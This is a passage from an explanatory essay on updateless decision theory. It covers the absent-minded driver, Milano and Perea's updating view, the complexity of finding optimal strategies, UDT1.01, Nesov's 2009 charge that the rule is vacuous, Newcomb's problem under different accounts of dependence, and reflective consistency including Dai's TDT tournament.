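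- The best strategy combines the coin toss with X and pays 5/4. From R and Y, the agent has to change its behaviour at two different observations to get there.

Double halving with EDT thus coordinates all the instances that share an observation, but not instances with different observations, which UDT1.1 was designed to coordinate. Tewolde and colleagues show that an evidential halver's equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game with one player per observation and a common payoff, as in the argument about Alice and Bob.

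Whether the best plan is guaranteed to pass a review of single actions also depends on how the model represents ignorance. The standard model sorts decision points into non-overlapping groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the points within a group. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the requirement that the groups not overlap and constructs a case in which the best advance plan fails the review.

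### Milano and Perea's dissent

In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) defend the fourth row of the table. They reject the common assumption that the driver learns nothing on seeing an exit. They divide the trip into two periods and combine these with the three destinations to get six possibilities. Seeing an exit rules out the one in which it is already the second period and the driver is on the bad road, having taken the first exit. If he gives the two periods equal weight within each trip and updates in the usual Bayesian way, his best probability of continuing is √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. This is lower than the 2/3 that was best in advance, but they see no inconsistency in changing a plan after learning something.

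Milano and Perea support this with a betting argument. Somebody offers the driver one bet before he leaves the bar and another at every exit he sees, each on whether he will end up safe, meaning at home or at the motel. They prove that he is immune to a guaranteed loss from such bets if and only if his odds on a safe ending are twice as high at an exit as they were in the bar.

Suppose a driver thinks, both in the bar and at each exit, that he has a 2/3 probability of ending up safe. In the bar, he accepts a bet that pays $2 if he ends up safe and costs $3.50 otherwise. At each exit, he accepts a bet that costs $1.25 if he ends up safe and pays $3 otherwise. He expects to gain about 17 cents from each bet. If he ends up safe, he has taken the second bet twice and loses 2 × $1.25 − $2 = 50 cents. If not, he has taken it once and loses $3.50 − $3 = 50 cents.

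The theorem is a good argument that a driver who judges each bet separately should be a thirder, but it doesn't single out 0.53 as the probability of continuing. A causal thirder who continues with probability 2/3 gives a safe ending odds of 2 to 1 in the bar and 4 to 1 at an exit, as the theorem requires. An evidential halver also escapes this argument, because he notices that accepting the second bet at one exit means accepting it at the other. He therefore values the bet at minus 67 cents and declines it.

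The figure of 0.53 comes from also assuming that the driver's new probability of continuing will apply at both exits. Milano and Perea argue that the driver is the same person at both exits, with the same ways of reasoning, so it seems odd to suppose that he could change his mind at one and not at the other. Defenders of UDT would agree that both choices change together, but they would not also reweight the trips by the number of exits, and they would earn 1.33 instead of 1.28.

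Milano and Perea accept that a driver who must commit in advance should pick a probability of 2/3. In their view, he would then be a passenger in his own car, and a driver who is free to choose at the exit would regret the commitment. Updateless agents and agents that update differ partly on whether that regret should count against the commitment.

### How hard the best strategy is to find

Tewolde and colleagues show that an agent with imperfect recall cannot in general expect to find its best strategy efficiently. Deciding whether any strategy reaches a given average payoff is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for a large family of problems where nobody has found any. It remains NP-hard when the agent has only one observation and no play lasts longer than three moves. A cleverer search through the list of strategies could get around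 the counts at the start of this section, but not this result. Under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always get as close as desired to the optimum. With perfect recall, the time needed to find the best strategy grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem.

Equilibria for CDT with thirding are a more realistic target. Tewolde and colleagues prove that they are exactly the strategies that pass the standard first-order test for a maximum, meaning that no small change of probabilities raises the average at a positive rate. An agent can look for them by *gradient ascent*, repeatedly adjusting the probabilities a little in the direction that raises the average fastest. In a broad class of games, finding an approximate equilibrium is complete for the complexity class CLS. This problem can still be hard in the worst case, but it cannot be NP-hard unless another widely held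 conjecture about complexity is false.

The agent gets an equilibrium this way, but it may be a poor one, like always choosing C in the example above. Deciding whether any equilibrium reaches a given payoff is also NP-hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to several players, including teams whose members can communicate only a little. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) is more practical and focuses on CDT equilibria because they suit optimization algorithms.

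### UDT1.01

UDT1.01, a 2024 proposal for agents with little computing power, applies a similar idea to updateless choice. It starts from the question of when the effect of one instance's action is well defined without knowing what the other instances do. The simplest case is when the payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on the action for a single observation, as in the umbrella example.

The proposal places a weaker condition on how the environment responds to the agent. An environment is *locally affine* if making an action slightly more likely in one situation changes the probability of each later observation by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the strategy. For every pair of situations, a single number can then express how strongly the action in one affects what happens in the other. For example, if switching an action changes the probability of an observation by 3 percentage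 points, its influence is 0.03. A description of the environment needs these numbers only for pairs of situations, not for every complete strategy, so it is exponentially smaller.

This condition does not make separate choices optimal, because utility can still depend on a combination of actions. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent fights. Each step responds to p in a straight line, but the overall payoff does not:

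0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The best p is 1/4, which has a value of 9/16. The value of fighting a little more often depends on how often the agent already fights, so the agent cannot evaluate one action without estimating its own strategy.

UDT1.01 therefore has the agent predict its own behaviour and take whichever action would raise expected utility if it were slightly more likely. In the monster game, the agent fights when it predicts a probability of fighting below 1/4 and plays safe when it predicts one above 1/4. If it is good at predicting itself, its forecast should settle near 1/4, and it will fight about a quarter of the time without tossing a coin.

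The agent needs less computation this way, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the best strategy. It climbs towards a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. In the button game, copies that both press button 2 with probability q earn 200q² + 100(1 − q)² dollars each on average, which rises with q only when q is above 1/3. Copies that start out expecting to press button 2 less often than that will move towards button 1 and end up with $100 each, whereas agents using UDT1.1 would compare the two peaks and get $200 each. The hope is that UDT1.01 will work well for agents with many possible observations, because gradient methods often do well when there are many quantities to adjust. That hope is based on experience with other problems, and the button game shows that the method can fail when there are few quantities to adjust.

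## Is "choose the best strategy" an empty rule?

All the methods described so far, from comparing whole strategies to UDT1.01's small adjustments, aim for the strategy with the highest expected utility under the prior. Nesov helped start this line of work with counterfactual mugging, but in August 2009 he doubted, in the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, that this aim amounted to much of a theory. The argument that followed helps to show which parts of UDT have any content.

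### The exchange of August 2009

Dai had argued in the thread that people who did not already follow TDT might have good reason not to adopt it. Nesov replied that he didn't want to become a TDT agent either. He thought a TDT agent would want to rewrite itself to be more updateless, for the same reason that a CDT agent would want to rewrite itself toward TDT. But he described the updateless idea as choosing a function from states of knowledge to actions, and called this "a rather vacuous statement". He wrote that it achieved reflective consistency more or less by definition and explained little about the structure of preference or how to choose the strategy.

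Yudkowsky answered that Dai's version was a genuine theory, because a Dai agent makes the right decision when it needs one and does not have to fix a strategy for all time at some special moment beforehand. In a related exchange, he said this mattered to him because if the agent's instances coordinate "off-stage", before any of them acts, whoever does the coordinating needs a decision theory too.

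Nesov thought this misdescribed his view, because he had never supposed that anyone computed the strategy separately from the instances' own decisions. In his view, each instance looks for the action that gives the best overall result given what the other instances will do, while they do the same. He considered this mutual dependence the substance of the theory. The instances can coordinate only through the algorithm they share and the logical relations between their states of knowledge.

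One advantage of the loop is that an instance can allow for another's mistakes. In the game with two copies, numbered 1 and 2, they earn $20 between them if they give different answers. The best strategy, after breaking the tie, is "A on 1, B on 2". If copy 1 miscalculates and answers B, and copy 2 just looks up its own entry, copy 2 also answers B and they get nothing. If copy 2 foresees the mistake, it answers A and they collect the $20.

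However, even if each action in the loop is the best response to the others, changing two actions together might still improve the result. For example, two copies that both press button 1 for $100 satisfy Nesov's description as he stated it, even though both could have pressed button 2 for $200. He needed the shared algorithm to do more than keep the actions consistent, but he did not explain how it would.

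He did see that if local decisions must coordinate through logical relations alone, it hardly matters whether they belong to the same agent, and the problem becomes how any agents can cooperate.

In the original sentence, Nesov complains that the rule is true by definition, that it does not specify the prior or the utility function, and that it does not specify what depends on the agent's choice of strategy. These complaints need separate answers.

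### Whether the rule is true by definition

By definition, if a strategy has the highest expected utility from some prior, no other strategy scores higher from that prior. Nesov was right that this makes a certain kind of consistency easy to achieve. But UDT also requires the agent to act on the ranking after it has made an observation, and an agent can violate that requirement.

"Take the action that is best given everything you know" sounds at least as much like a truism as "choose the best strategy," but the two instructions conflict in counterfactual mugging. Paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under the agent's prior and a loss of $100 once the agent takes the heads result as given. An agent can follow either instruction consistently, so neither is true by definition.

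Once the prior, the utilities and the dependence are specified, the rule also excludes other behaviour. It requires the absent-minded driver to continue with probability 2/3, which rules out both the 4/9 that a driver who keeps recalculating settles on and the 0.53 that Milano and Perea defend. In the coin game with prizes of $10 and $20, it forbids taking $10 both times, which local choice can permit.

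Other theories lack even the consistency that Nesov thought came by definition. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski describes a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. He calls the requirement to avoid this rather strict, since CDT fails it in Newcomb's problem. A theory can meet a demanding condition by construction without being trivial, just as a program built to sort lists always returns sorted lists.

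Some people understand what "best" means in this rule and still reject it, rightly or wrongly. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* describes a view that treats a person before an observation and the same person after it as different decision-makers with different evidence. They mostly share values, and the earlier one may make commitments that influence the later one, but they don't both have to accept either one's information as the right basis for deciding. On this view, the later person doesn't have to follow a strategy just because it scores best from the prior.

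A milder response is to accept the ranking of strategies but deny that it competes with other theories. The LessWrong post *Coherent Care* attributes to Daniel Herrmann the view that UDT and EDT answer different questions, because UDT applies EDT's test to strategies and EDT applies it to acts. The post compares this with William MacAskill's suggestion that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. *Coherent Care* argues against this reconciliation. One difficulty is that a person whom Omega asks for $100 can get one verdict on the strategy and another on the act, but can do only one thing. If the verdict on strategies doesn't bear on which act to choose, the rule only evaluates dispositions, although UDT was meant to guide decisions.

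### Any strategy is best for somebody

The complaint about preferences is correct as far as it goes. For any strategy, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent's outputs match that strategy and 0 to every other history. That strategy then has an expected utility of 1, and no other strategy can score higher. Dai's formalism allows this because it doesn't limit which features of a history an agent may care about.

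Less contrived preferences can have the same effect. Suppose an agent dislikes handing money to Omega as much as losing another $10,000. Under a 50–50 prior, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $10,100 = −$50 compared with refusing, so the best strategy is to refuse. An unusual prior can also make refusing the best strategy. If the agent weights the heads world by h and the tails world by 1 − h, paying is better only when 10,000(1 − h) > 100h, that is, when h is below about 99 per cent. An agent that weights heads at 99.5 per cent therefore refuses. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the agent updated, dislikes paying, or started with a lopsided prior.

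Ordinary expected-utility theory has the same freedom. In the umbrella example, the walker who hears a forecast of rain should take the umbrella if getting soaked has a value of 0. A walker who values getting soaked above 5, or who thinks the chance of rain is below 40 per cent, should leave it behind. Yudkowsky illustrates the general point with apples: logic doesn't require all apples to be equally valuable, and somebody may prefer particular apples to others. Critics in that debate fairly warn that if outcomes are described finely enough, a utility function can be fitted to nearly any behaviour, and the theory then predicts almost nothing. Both theories get their content from what people independently assume about an agent's aims. The puzzles in this literature supply that content by stating the payoffs in dollars.

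The parallel is not perfect, however, because the usual arguments for maximizing expected utility lose some of their force for an agent that chooses a whole strategy. Those arguments typically involve a series of choices. The person who pays two pennies to move the switch to X and back to Y makes a pair of choices that no single utility function describes. Someone who picks one plan for the whole day would never pay both pennies, since leaving the switch at Y gives the same chances of a prize with more money left over, and they can avoid this loss without maximizing expected utility. A LessWrong commenter concluded more generally that an updateless agent makes only one decision, so it has no second decision to make consistent with the first, and therefore no reason of this kind for its preferences to take the form of expected utility. The same commenter still found it natural to want some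 sort of coherence between an agent's actions and its preferences.

The prior also matters for longer in UDT. An updating agent that starts with a strange prior will usually lose it as evidence comes in, but a UDT agent always scores its strategies by the same weights, as the No-mega example showed. Leaving the prior unspecified is therefore a larger omission in UDT than in a theory that updates, though of the same kind.

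### Newcomb's problem under three kinds of dependence

Even with the prior and the utilities fixed, "choose the best strategy" does not determine what to do in Newcomb's problem. The agent always sees the same two boxes and the same offer, so apart from randomizing it has only two strategies. Its observation rules nothing out, so updating makes no difference. The answer depends entirely on what the agent thinks varies with its strategy. In the table, the Predictor is again right 99 per cent of the time, and p is the probability that box B is already full.

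| Dependence | Value of "one box" | Value of "both boxes" | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, counted from after the prediction | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | both boxes |
| Causal, counted from before the prediction | 990,000 | 11,000 | one box |
| Logical | 990,000 | 11,000 | one box |

An agent that counts causal effects from after the prediction can follow the rule and still take both boxes. It asks what would happen if it adopted each strategy now. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* points out that CDT's calculation leaves the probability that box B is full at its base rate, whichever act the agent considers. Evaluating strategies instead of acts doesn't change this, because a strategy adopted after the Predictor has left can't cause the forecast either.

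An agent that counts effects from before the prediction is like one that learns of the game a day early. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one box at this stage should do so. On his account, committing turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer makes a decision. A causal theorist can therefore accept the 990,000 as the value of installing a plan in advance, and still advise anyone who reaches the boxes without such a plan to take both.

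With logical dependence, the agent doesn't need to choose a date. Yudkowsky's graph links the agent's computation to the forecast. Dai's UDT agent takes one box only if its mathematical intuition module, which *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves unspecified, also links the two. With these prizes, the module has to give a full box a probability more than a tenth of a percentage point higher if the agent returns "one box" than if it returns "both boxes".

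Counting causal effects from an earlier date gives the same figures here as using logical dependence, but not always. If the Predictor examined an agent at 6:59 a.m. and the agent counts causal effects from 7 a.m., it still takes both boxes, like the CDT agent that revises its reasoning at 7. An agent that uses logical dependence takes only one. The two methods also disagree in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy made at 6:59. A strategy that one copy adopts at 7 a.m. has no causal influence on the other, so an agent that counts causal effects defects, while one that uses logical dependence cooperates. To get the answers that UDT's supporters want, a causal theorist would have to move the starting date back for each new predictor or copy.

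Philosophers have described both causal and evidential versions of strategy choice, under the name cohesive decision theory. An evidential version also takes one box. In the chewing-gum case, it might abstain if adopting a strategy of chewing is evidence of having the gene, while a causal version would chew. The rule "maximize expected utility" likewise doesn't settle the choice between CDT and EDT, so each of those theories adds an account of dependence. Updateless theories must also add one, and the account that Dai and Yudkowsky favour is the least developed of the three.

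Dai gave an example in the 2009 thread in which this gap leaves both players worse off. Two UDT agents play his turn-by-turn prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one defects. The second player doesn't update on the move it sees, so their choices stay logically linked and both can cooperate. But if the second player has enough computing power to simulate the first exactly, its mathematical intuition can work out the first player's move. It is then no longer uncertain about that move, so it no longer treats the two choices as correlated. Defecting now looks better by 1, so the second player defects. The first player expects this and defects too, and each gets 1.

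Nesov asked why the second player would bring about mutual defection. Dai replied that it had no choice, because the agent optimizes its output, not how the module that evaluates outputs works. Banning exact simulation would not work in general, since a rock-paper-scissors player who can simulate an opponent should do so. Elsewhere in the *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* thread, Yudkowsky said that a central intuition behind his theory was that extra computing power or knowledge should never harm a rational agent. By that standard, something has gone wrong in Dai's example. Ranking whole strategies cannot fix this, because the agent would rank them with the same module.

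Nesov, who treated an agent's prior and utility function as parts of its preferences, suggested treating its logical uncertainty the same way. Its preferences would then extend to mathematical structures. This would make the theory neater, but it would also weaken the rule. If an agent could hold any view about which computations are linked, one that took both boxes in Newcomb's problem could claim to be following the best strategy by its own standards, and nobody could show that it had made an error.

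### A standard for strategies and a way of finding them

Nesov's phrase "how to choose the strategy" can also refer to the search itself. "Take the shortest route through these fifty towns" is a definite instruction, and anyone with a map can check which of two routes is shorter, but it doesn't include a method for finding the shortest one. "Choose the strategy with the highest expected utility" likewise gives a criterion without a search method. UDT1.1 turns it into a procedure by scoring every strategy, which is rarely feasible for an agent. Nesov accepted this, and described the best overall strategy as belonging more to the definition of an agent's preference than to its actual computations. He said those computations would only ever be approximations, often too rough to reach the best strategy.

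In another LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that a UDT agent has to work out its entire strategy before it can decide anything, because some being might reward a particular combination of responses to different puzzles. Another replied that the agent only has to prove what the best strategy prescribes in the present situation.

It can be easy to work out one part of the best strategy without working out the rest. Take again the agent with about 206 trillion strategies, and suppose that what it does on seeing Newcomb's boxes affects only the payoff in the Newcomb world. For every strategy that takes both boxes, there is another that differs only in taking one box and earns $979,000 more in that world. The agent can therefore tell that the best strategy takes one box by comparing just two payoffs.

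The worry about combinations is still sound. Suppose a being fines an agent $1,000,000 if it would both take one box and pay Omega, and the Newcomb world and the mugging world have equal weight. Refusing to pay Omega costs the agent $4,950 in the mugging world, and taking both boxes costs it $979,000 in the Newcomb world. If the being's world has more than about half a per cent of the mugging world's weight, the best strategy is to take one box and refuse Omega. An agent that considered only the mugging would pay, and would be wrong by its own criterion. The second commenter answered that agents may neglect such beings because they are presumably much rarer than the puzzles they combine. That is a reasonable approximation, but it relies on a judgment about the prior that the rule does not supply.

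Yudkowsky's defence of Dai also holds for UDT1.1, Dai's later revision of UDT1, which was the version Yudkowsky praised in August 2009. In UDT1.1, each instance works out the whole strategy, or whatever it can prove about it, when it has to act. "From the prior" specifies the information an agent uses to score its strategies, so the scoring doesn't have to happen in advance.

Nesov's charge that the rule is "vacuous" was too strong if it means that the rule permits everything, since an agent with known aims and expectations can break it. The charge is fair if it means that the rule leaves much for other theories to supply. The rule's openness about utility is no worse than in ordinary decision theory, but its openness about the prior is somewhat worse. The most serious gap is the lack of an account of how outcomes depend on the strategy chosen. Different accounts give opposite answers to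 Newcomb's problem, so people who say only that they choose the best strategy have not yet committed to taking one box or two.

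## What does reflective consistency require, and which theories meet it?

Nesov granted that an agent that chooses the best strategy is reflectively consistent, but thought this was true more or less by definition. The other theories do not meet this requirement so easily, and whether any agent meets it depends on the problems it expects to face.

### Consistent plans and consistent procedures

A *dynamically consistent* agent makes the choice it would earlier have committed itself to. A *reflectively consistent* agent never wishes it had a different decision procedure. In Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, an agent fails this test if it would rewrite its procedure or merely wishes the procedure were different. An agent that cannot edit its own procedure therefore still fails if it looks ahead to Newcomb's problem and wishes it were the sort of agent that takes one box.

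Dynamic inconsistency implies reflective inconsistency. Suppose that at 7 a.m. an agent decides to take action A at 9 a.m., but at 8 a.m., having learned nothing new, it decides on action B instead. Suppose also that its payoff depends on the action and not on when it decides. At 6 a.m. the agent can compare the two actions, and it would prefer a different decision procedure whichever action has the higher payoff. If A does, it would prefer a procedure that still chooses A at 8 a.m., and if B does, it would prefer one that already chooses B at 7 a.m.

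In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz argues that some forms of CDT let an agent rationally choose a plan that it could not rationally carry out. This can happen even when the agent's desires are stable and it learns nothing relevant between choices.

A bad procedure can pass the reflective test. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that always takes the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. It would choose its decision theory the same way, and since no theory comes before "alphabetical", it would never want to change. A CDT agent could also pass if it valued causal reasoning for its own sake more than any sum of money. Yudkowsky calls this kind of consistency trivial. His argument concerns agents that care only about outcomes, such as money or a cure for a daughter's cancer.

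### Which problems are fair?

No procedure can pass the test on every conceivable problem. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence offers a parent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent chooses by alphabetical order. The superintelligence reads thoughts, so a parent who takes box A after calculating that this would save the child does not meet its condition. A parent who could edit their own procedure should add an exception for this choice. Yudkowsky does not count this against the original procedure, and would think worse of any procedure that refused the edit. Someone could set a similar trap for followers of any theory, including one that chooses alphabetically.

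Reflective consistency is relative to a class of problems. Yudkowsky sorts problems by which facts about the agent help determine its payoff. In an *action-determined* problem, only the acts the agent has performed matter. In a *decision-determined* problem, the agent's choice can also matter before the agent acts, because somebody predicts it. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because the choice matters both when the Predictor decides whether to fill the box and when the agent takes one box or both. The reasoning behind the choice doesn't affect the payoff.

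Counterfactual mugging needs a wider class, in which payoffs can depend on what the agent would do after observations it never makes. Each row of this table includes the problems in the rows above it:

| What the payoff may depend on | Example | Theory suited to the class |
|---|---|---|
| acts already performed | taking an umbrella | CDT |
| the choice at a decision the agent faces, including predictions of it | Newcomb's problem | TDT |
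| what the agent would do after any observation | counterfactual mugging | UDT1.1 |
| how the agent reaches its choice | Alphabetical Box | none |

It can be hard to tell which row a problem belongs in. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem belongs in the last row, because his Predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the player to decide by tossing a coin. Past results can also be misleading. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. The payoff seems to depend only on the choice, but people with a certain gene would recover from B in a day, and none of them has ever taken it.

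Parfit's hitchhiker also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's definition of decision-determined problems, which allows payoffs to depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay dies in the desert and never faces the decision. Yet Yudkowsky treats the case as decision-determined and uses it to defend the fairness of the whole class.

Yudkowsky needs a defence because causal theorists regard Newcomb's problem as unfair. They say that the purpose of choosing is to bring about good effects, and that a Predictor who rewards dispositions might as well reward people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with the example of the hitchhiker's driver, who spends $20 on food and petrol and wants $100 back. She has no opinion about rationality, and could think of travellers as boxes, some of which produce $100 when she takes them to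 the city.

She also doesn't have to be a perfect judge of character. Yudkowsky says that if other people's treatment of an agent depends on its disposition by even 0.0001, CDT calculates the wrong expected value. With a $1,000,000 prize, the error is $100. That is too little to justify leaving $1,000 behind, but it could change a decision about exactly how much to spend on something.

The philosopher James Joyce defends CDT through a character, Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000 and misses the million that Irene receives. Rachel admits she would have been better off as Irene's type, but says she is wishing for Irene's options and doesn't endorse Irene's choice. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel needs to share only Irene's disposition to take one box. By contrast, someone with the gene in the chewing-gum case might envy people without it, but no decision procedure would change her genes. Both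 sides therefore accept that Rachel is reflectively inconsistent on Newcomb's problem, but they disagree about whether that is a defect in her theory.

### What CDT and EDT would turn into

A CDT agent that revises its procedure at 7 a.m. will, as explained earlier, take one box only with predictors who examine it after that. Suppose it will face Newcomb's boxes at 9 a.m. and the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. If the Predictor examined it at 6 a.m., the chance that box B is full stays at 1 per cent whatever the agent does now. By CDT's own calculation, an examination after the review and one before it compare as follows:

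| When the Predictor examines the agent | Value of keeping CDT | Value of a rewrite that takes one box |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m., after the review | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| 6 a.m., before the review | $11,000 | $10,000 |

An agent that did its review at 5 a.m. would take one box in both cases, so the theory a CDT agent ends up with depends on when it can change.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes the result as "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT". The 2010 paper gives a more favorable account, using an imaginary agent called Gloria who knows the payoff of each choice in any decision-determined problem and makes the choice with the highest payoff. Reena, a causal agent who can make binding resolutions, resolves to do whatever Gloria would do, and so becomes Gloria completely. This works if Reena resolves before anyone has examined her. Otherwise, she has no causal reason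 to apply her resolution to predictions already made.

The rewritten CDT agent does better than TDT in one respect. If Omega will examine the agent after 7 a.m. and then toss its coin, a rule of paying in counterfactual mugging would cause Omega to predict that the agent will pay. The CDT agent will therefore install that rule too, whereas a TDT agent that has not rewritten itself will refuse to pay.

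An EDT agent judges a rewrite of itself by what the rewrite indicates, so its failures differ from a CDT agent's. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem however long ago the Predictor examined it, so it has no reason to rewrite itself for that case. In the mugging, however, it would want to bind itself before learning the result. Suppose Omega makes its prediction and tosses the coin at 6 a.m., and at 7 a.m. the agent still doesn't know how it landed. An EDT agent values a binding promise to pay at $4,950, because making the promise is evidence that Omega predicted payment. A CDT agent values it at minus $50, because the promise cannot affect the prediction and has an even chance of costing $100. Once the agents know that the coin landed heads, neither will make the promise.

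Demski gives the more familiar example of mutually assured destruction, a threat that deters attacks only if the other side expects retaliation. Once an attack has happened, both CDT and EDT advise against retaliating if it would leave the agent worse off. An agent following either theory might therefore want to bind itself in advance to retaliate.

### TDT and the three-player tournament

Yudkowsky claims that TDT is reflectively consistent on decision-determined problems, where the payoff depends on the agent's choice and not on the algorithm that produces it. His argument relies on Gloria, an agent who makes the choice with the highest expected payoff in these problems. Since all agents who make the same choice have the same expected payoff, no other procedure can do better on average than hers, and she has no reason to want a different one. Yudkowsky designed TDT to make the same choices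 as Gloria, and it should do so if its causal graph correctly represents what depends on the choice.

Yudkowsky illustrates what goes wrong with CDT through a man called Randy, who can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange button for $10,000. The orange button also stops a deposit of $1,000,000 that would reach Randy's account on Wednesday. If Randy ignores the deposit when deciding, he will press orange. According to Yudkowsky, a CDT agent makes the same kind of mistake in Newcomb's problem, because its choice determines the prediction but it ignores this when choosing.

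The mugging falls outside TDT's class, because the payoff after tails depends on what the agent would do after heads. A TDT agent that expected the game would rewrite itself to pay. In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai offered a counterexample without counterfactual payments. Omega runs a tournament for three AI programs and supplies two of them. Both run TDT and cannot modify themselves; one's goal is paperclips and the other's is staples. You design the third program, and Omega's programs read its source code. Omega then picks two programs at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and neither is told which opponent it faces. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0.

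If you submit a CDT program, it will defect. Omega's programs are then in the same position as A and B in Dai's earlier example, who expected to make the same choice as each other but not necessarily as C. Cooperating is worth 2.5 to each of them and defecting 1, so they cooperate, and your program gets 6 if Omega picks it. If you submit a TDT program, all three cooperate and yours gets 5. You therefore do better by submitting CDT, even if you follow TDT yourself. Dai added that a TDT agent playing in person would rewrite itself to defect if it could.

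Yudkowsky answered that the game lies outside the class for which he had claimed consistency, because Omega's programs respond to how your program's decision depends on theirs, not just to whether it cooperates. Different algorithms therefore face different payoffs. He also argued that any reason for a TDT agent to become CDT should just make it defect, without any rewriting. Dai replied that the rewrite is a disguise, because Omega's programs can read the code and might respond differently to a TDT agent that plans to defect than to an agent that has always followed CDT.

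Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Omega's programs had a policy of defecting whenever somebody submitted a CDT program. The CDT program would then earn 1 instead of 6, so you would do better to submit a TDT program. Carrying out the policy would lower the payoff of each of Omega's programs by 1.5, but successful deterrence would raise their expected payoff from 2.5 to 5. Whether you should submit CDT despite the threat depends on who is responding to whom, and Yudkowsky listed the question of who acts first in such "timeless" negotiations as an open problem.

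Acting first in time doesn't make a player first in the logical order, because each player is reasoning about what the other will do. Dai suggested that the logical order depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B cannot simulate A, B can treat A's decision as a response to its own, while A has to take B's decision as given. In the game of chicken, B can then in effect commit to driving straight, leaving A to swerve. On this account, less computing power can be an advantage, but Yudkowsky regarded any regret at having more of it as a sign of reflective inconsistency. Other commenters pointed out that moving second is better in rock-paper-scissors and often in war. Yudkowsky thought that if both players in chicken wanted to go first, neither would succeed, but he had no general solution.

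Nesov argued that if many agents turn themselves into CDT agents to look committed, others will start to suspect that any CDT agent arose this way, and Dai's disguise will lose its value.

Yudkowsky (2016) returned to the problem in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample to LDT doing better than CDT*, using "logical decision theory" (LDT) as a general name for theories like TDT and UDT. A newcomer plays one prisoner's dilemma against each of 98 LDT agents, and no player knows another's code. With Dai's payoffs, an LDT newcomer earns 98 × 5 = 490 and a CDT newcomer earns 98 × 6 = 588.

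The page, from the reference site Arbital, gives two replies. One imagines an agent called LDT-Prime, which differs from the other LDT agents just enough that its choices are no longer correlated with theirs. LDT-Prime could defect as profitably as CDT and still take one box in Newcomb's problem, so CDT's success here does not depend on anything special about CDT. This is a good defence of the LDT family, but it also means that an LDT agent facing the tournament would rather be LDT-Prime. That is a failure of reflective consistency, unless the agent's attempt to break away from the other LDT agents would lead them to break away too.

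The other reply is that the tournament is unfair, because only the LDT newcomer faces 98 opponents that mirror its choice. Yudkowsky compares this to finding a $20 bill in a street where, two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm would pick the bill up. A CDT agent sees a fair contest for $20, while an LDT agent sees one in which only its own choice leads to deaths. The page concedes that such examples technically refute the claim that LDT agents end up rich on a strictly larger class of fair problems than CDT agents do. Each theory has its own standard of fairness, and the tournament is fair by CDT's standard.

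### Why a UDT1.1 agent would keep its procedure

Suppose the prior, the utility function and the account of dependence are all fixed, and every possible program for the agent implements one of a finite set of strategies. Let s* be the strategy UDT1.1 selects, so that EU(s*) ≥ EU(s) for every strategy s. The proof that the agent would not want to replace its procedure is short:

1. Take any replacement program R. It responds to each observation in some way, so it implements some strategy r.
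2. If outcomes depend on the agent's program only through its strategy, installing R is worth EU(r).
3. Since EU(r) ≤ EU(s*), the agent gains nothing by installing R.
4. UDT1.1 doesn't update, so an observation leaves every score unchanged. The agent will still see no gain in replacing its procedure after it has made the observation.

TDT and EDT can fail at the last step. When an agent following either theory learns that the coin in the mugging landed heads, it changes its ranking and ranks refusing to pay first, so its earlier self has a reason to stop it.

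The proof compares strategies only by the expected utility the agent assigns them, so someone with a more accurate prior may see that s* will do badly. The proof also requires any replacement to come from the set of strategies the agent has already considered. If the absent-minded driver can't randomize, his best strategy is always to continue, which is worth 1, but he would prefer to become a driver with a biased coin, who can average 4/3.

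Step 2 excludes problems like the Alphabetical Box, where the reward depends on the algorithm itself. It also excludes ordinary problems where time spent thinking lowers the payoff. Suppose an agent has to compare 206 trillion strategies, while a rival program has a table of the best answers. Both implement s*, but the rival responds at once, so if delay lowers the payoff at all, the agent would rather be the rival.

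Other agents cause trouble when they have different goals or react to the agent's code. The LessWrong post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* claims that UDT is optimal only for problems where all the players share one utility function, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma. A commenter who revisited Dai's tournament in 2026 similarly wrote that formal versions of UDT had aimed to solve games of pure coordination, which do not include the prisoner's dilemma. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* adds that a UDT agent is poorly equipped to tell which equilibrium it is in. The best strategy depends on what the other agents will do, but the agent chooses its strategy without using what it has observed about them.

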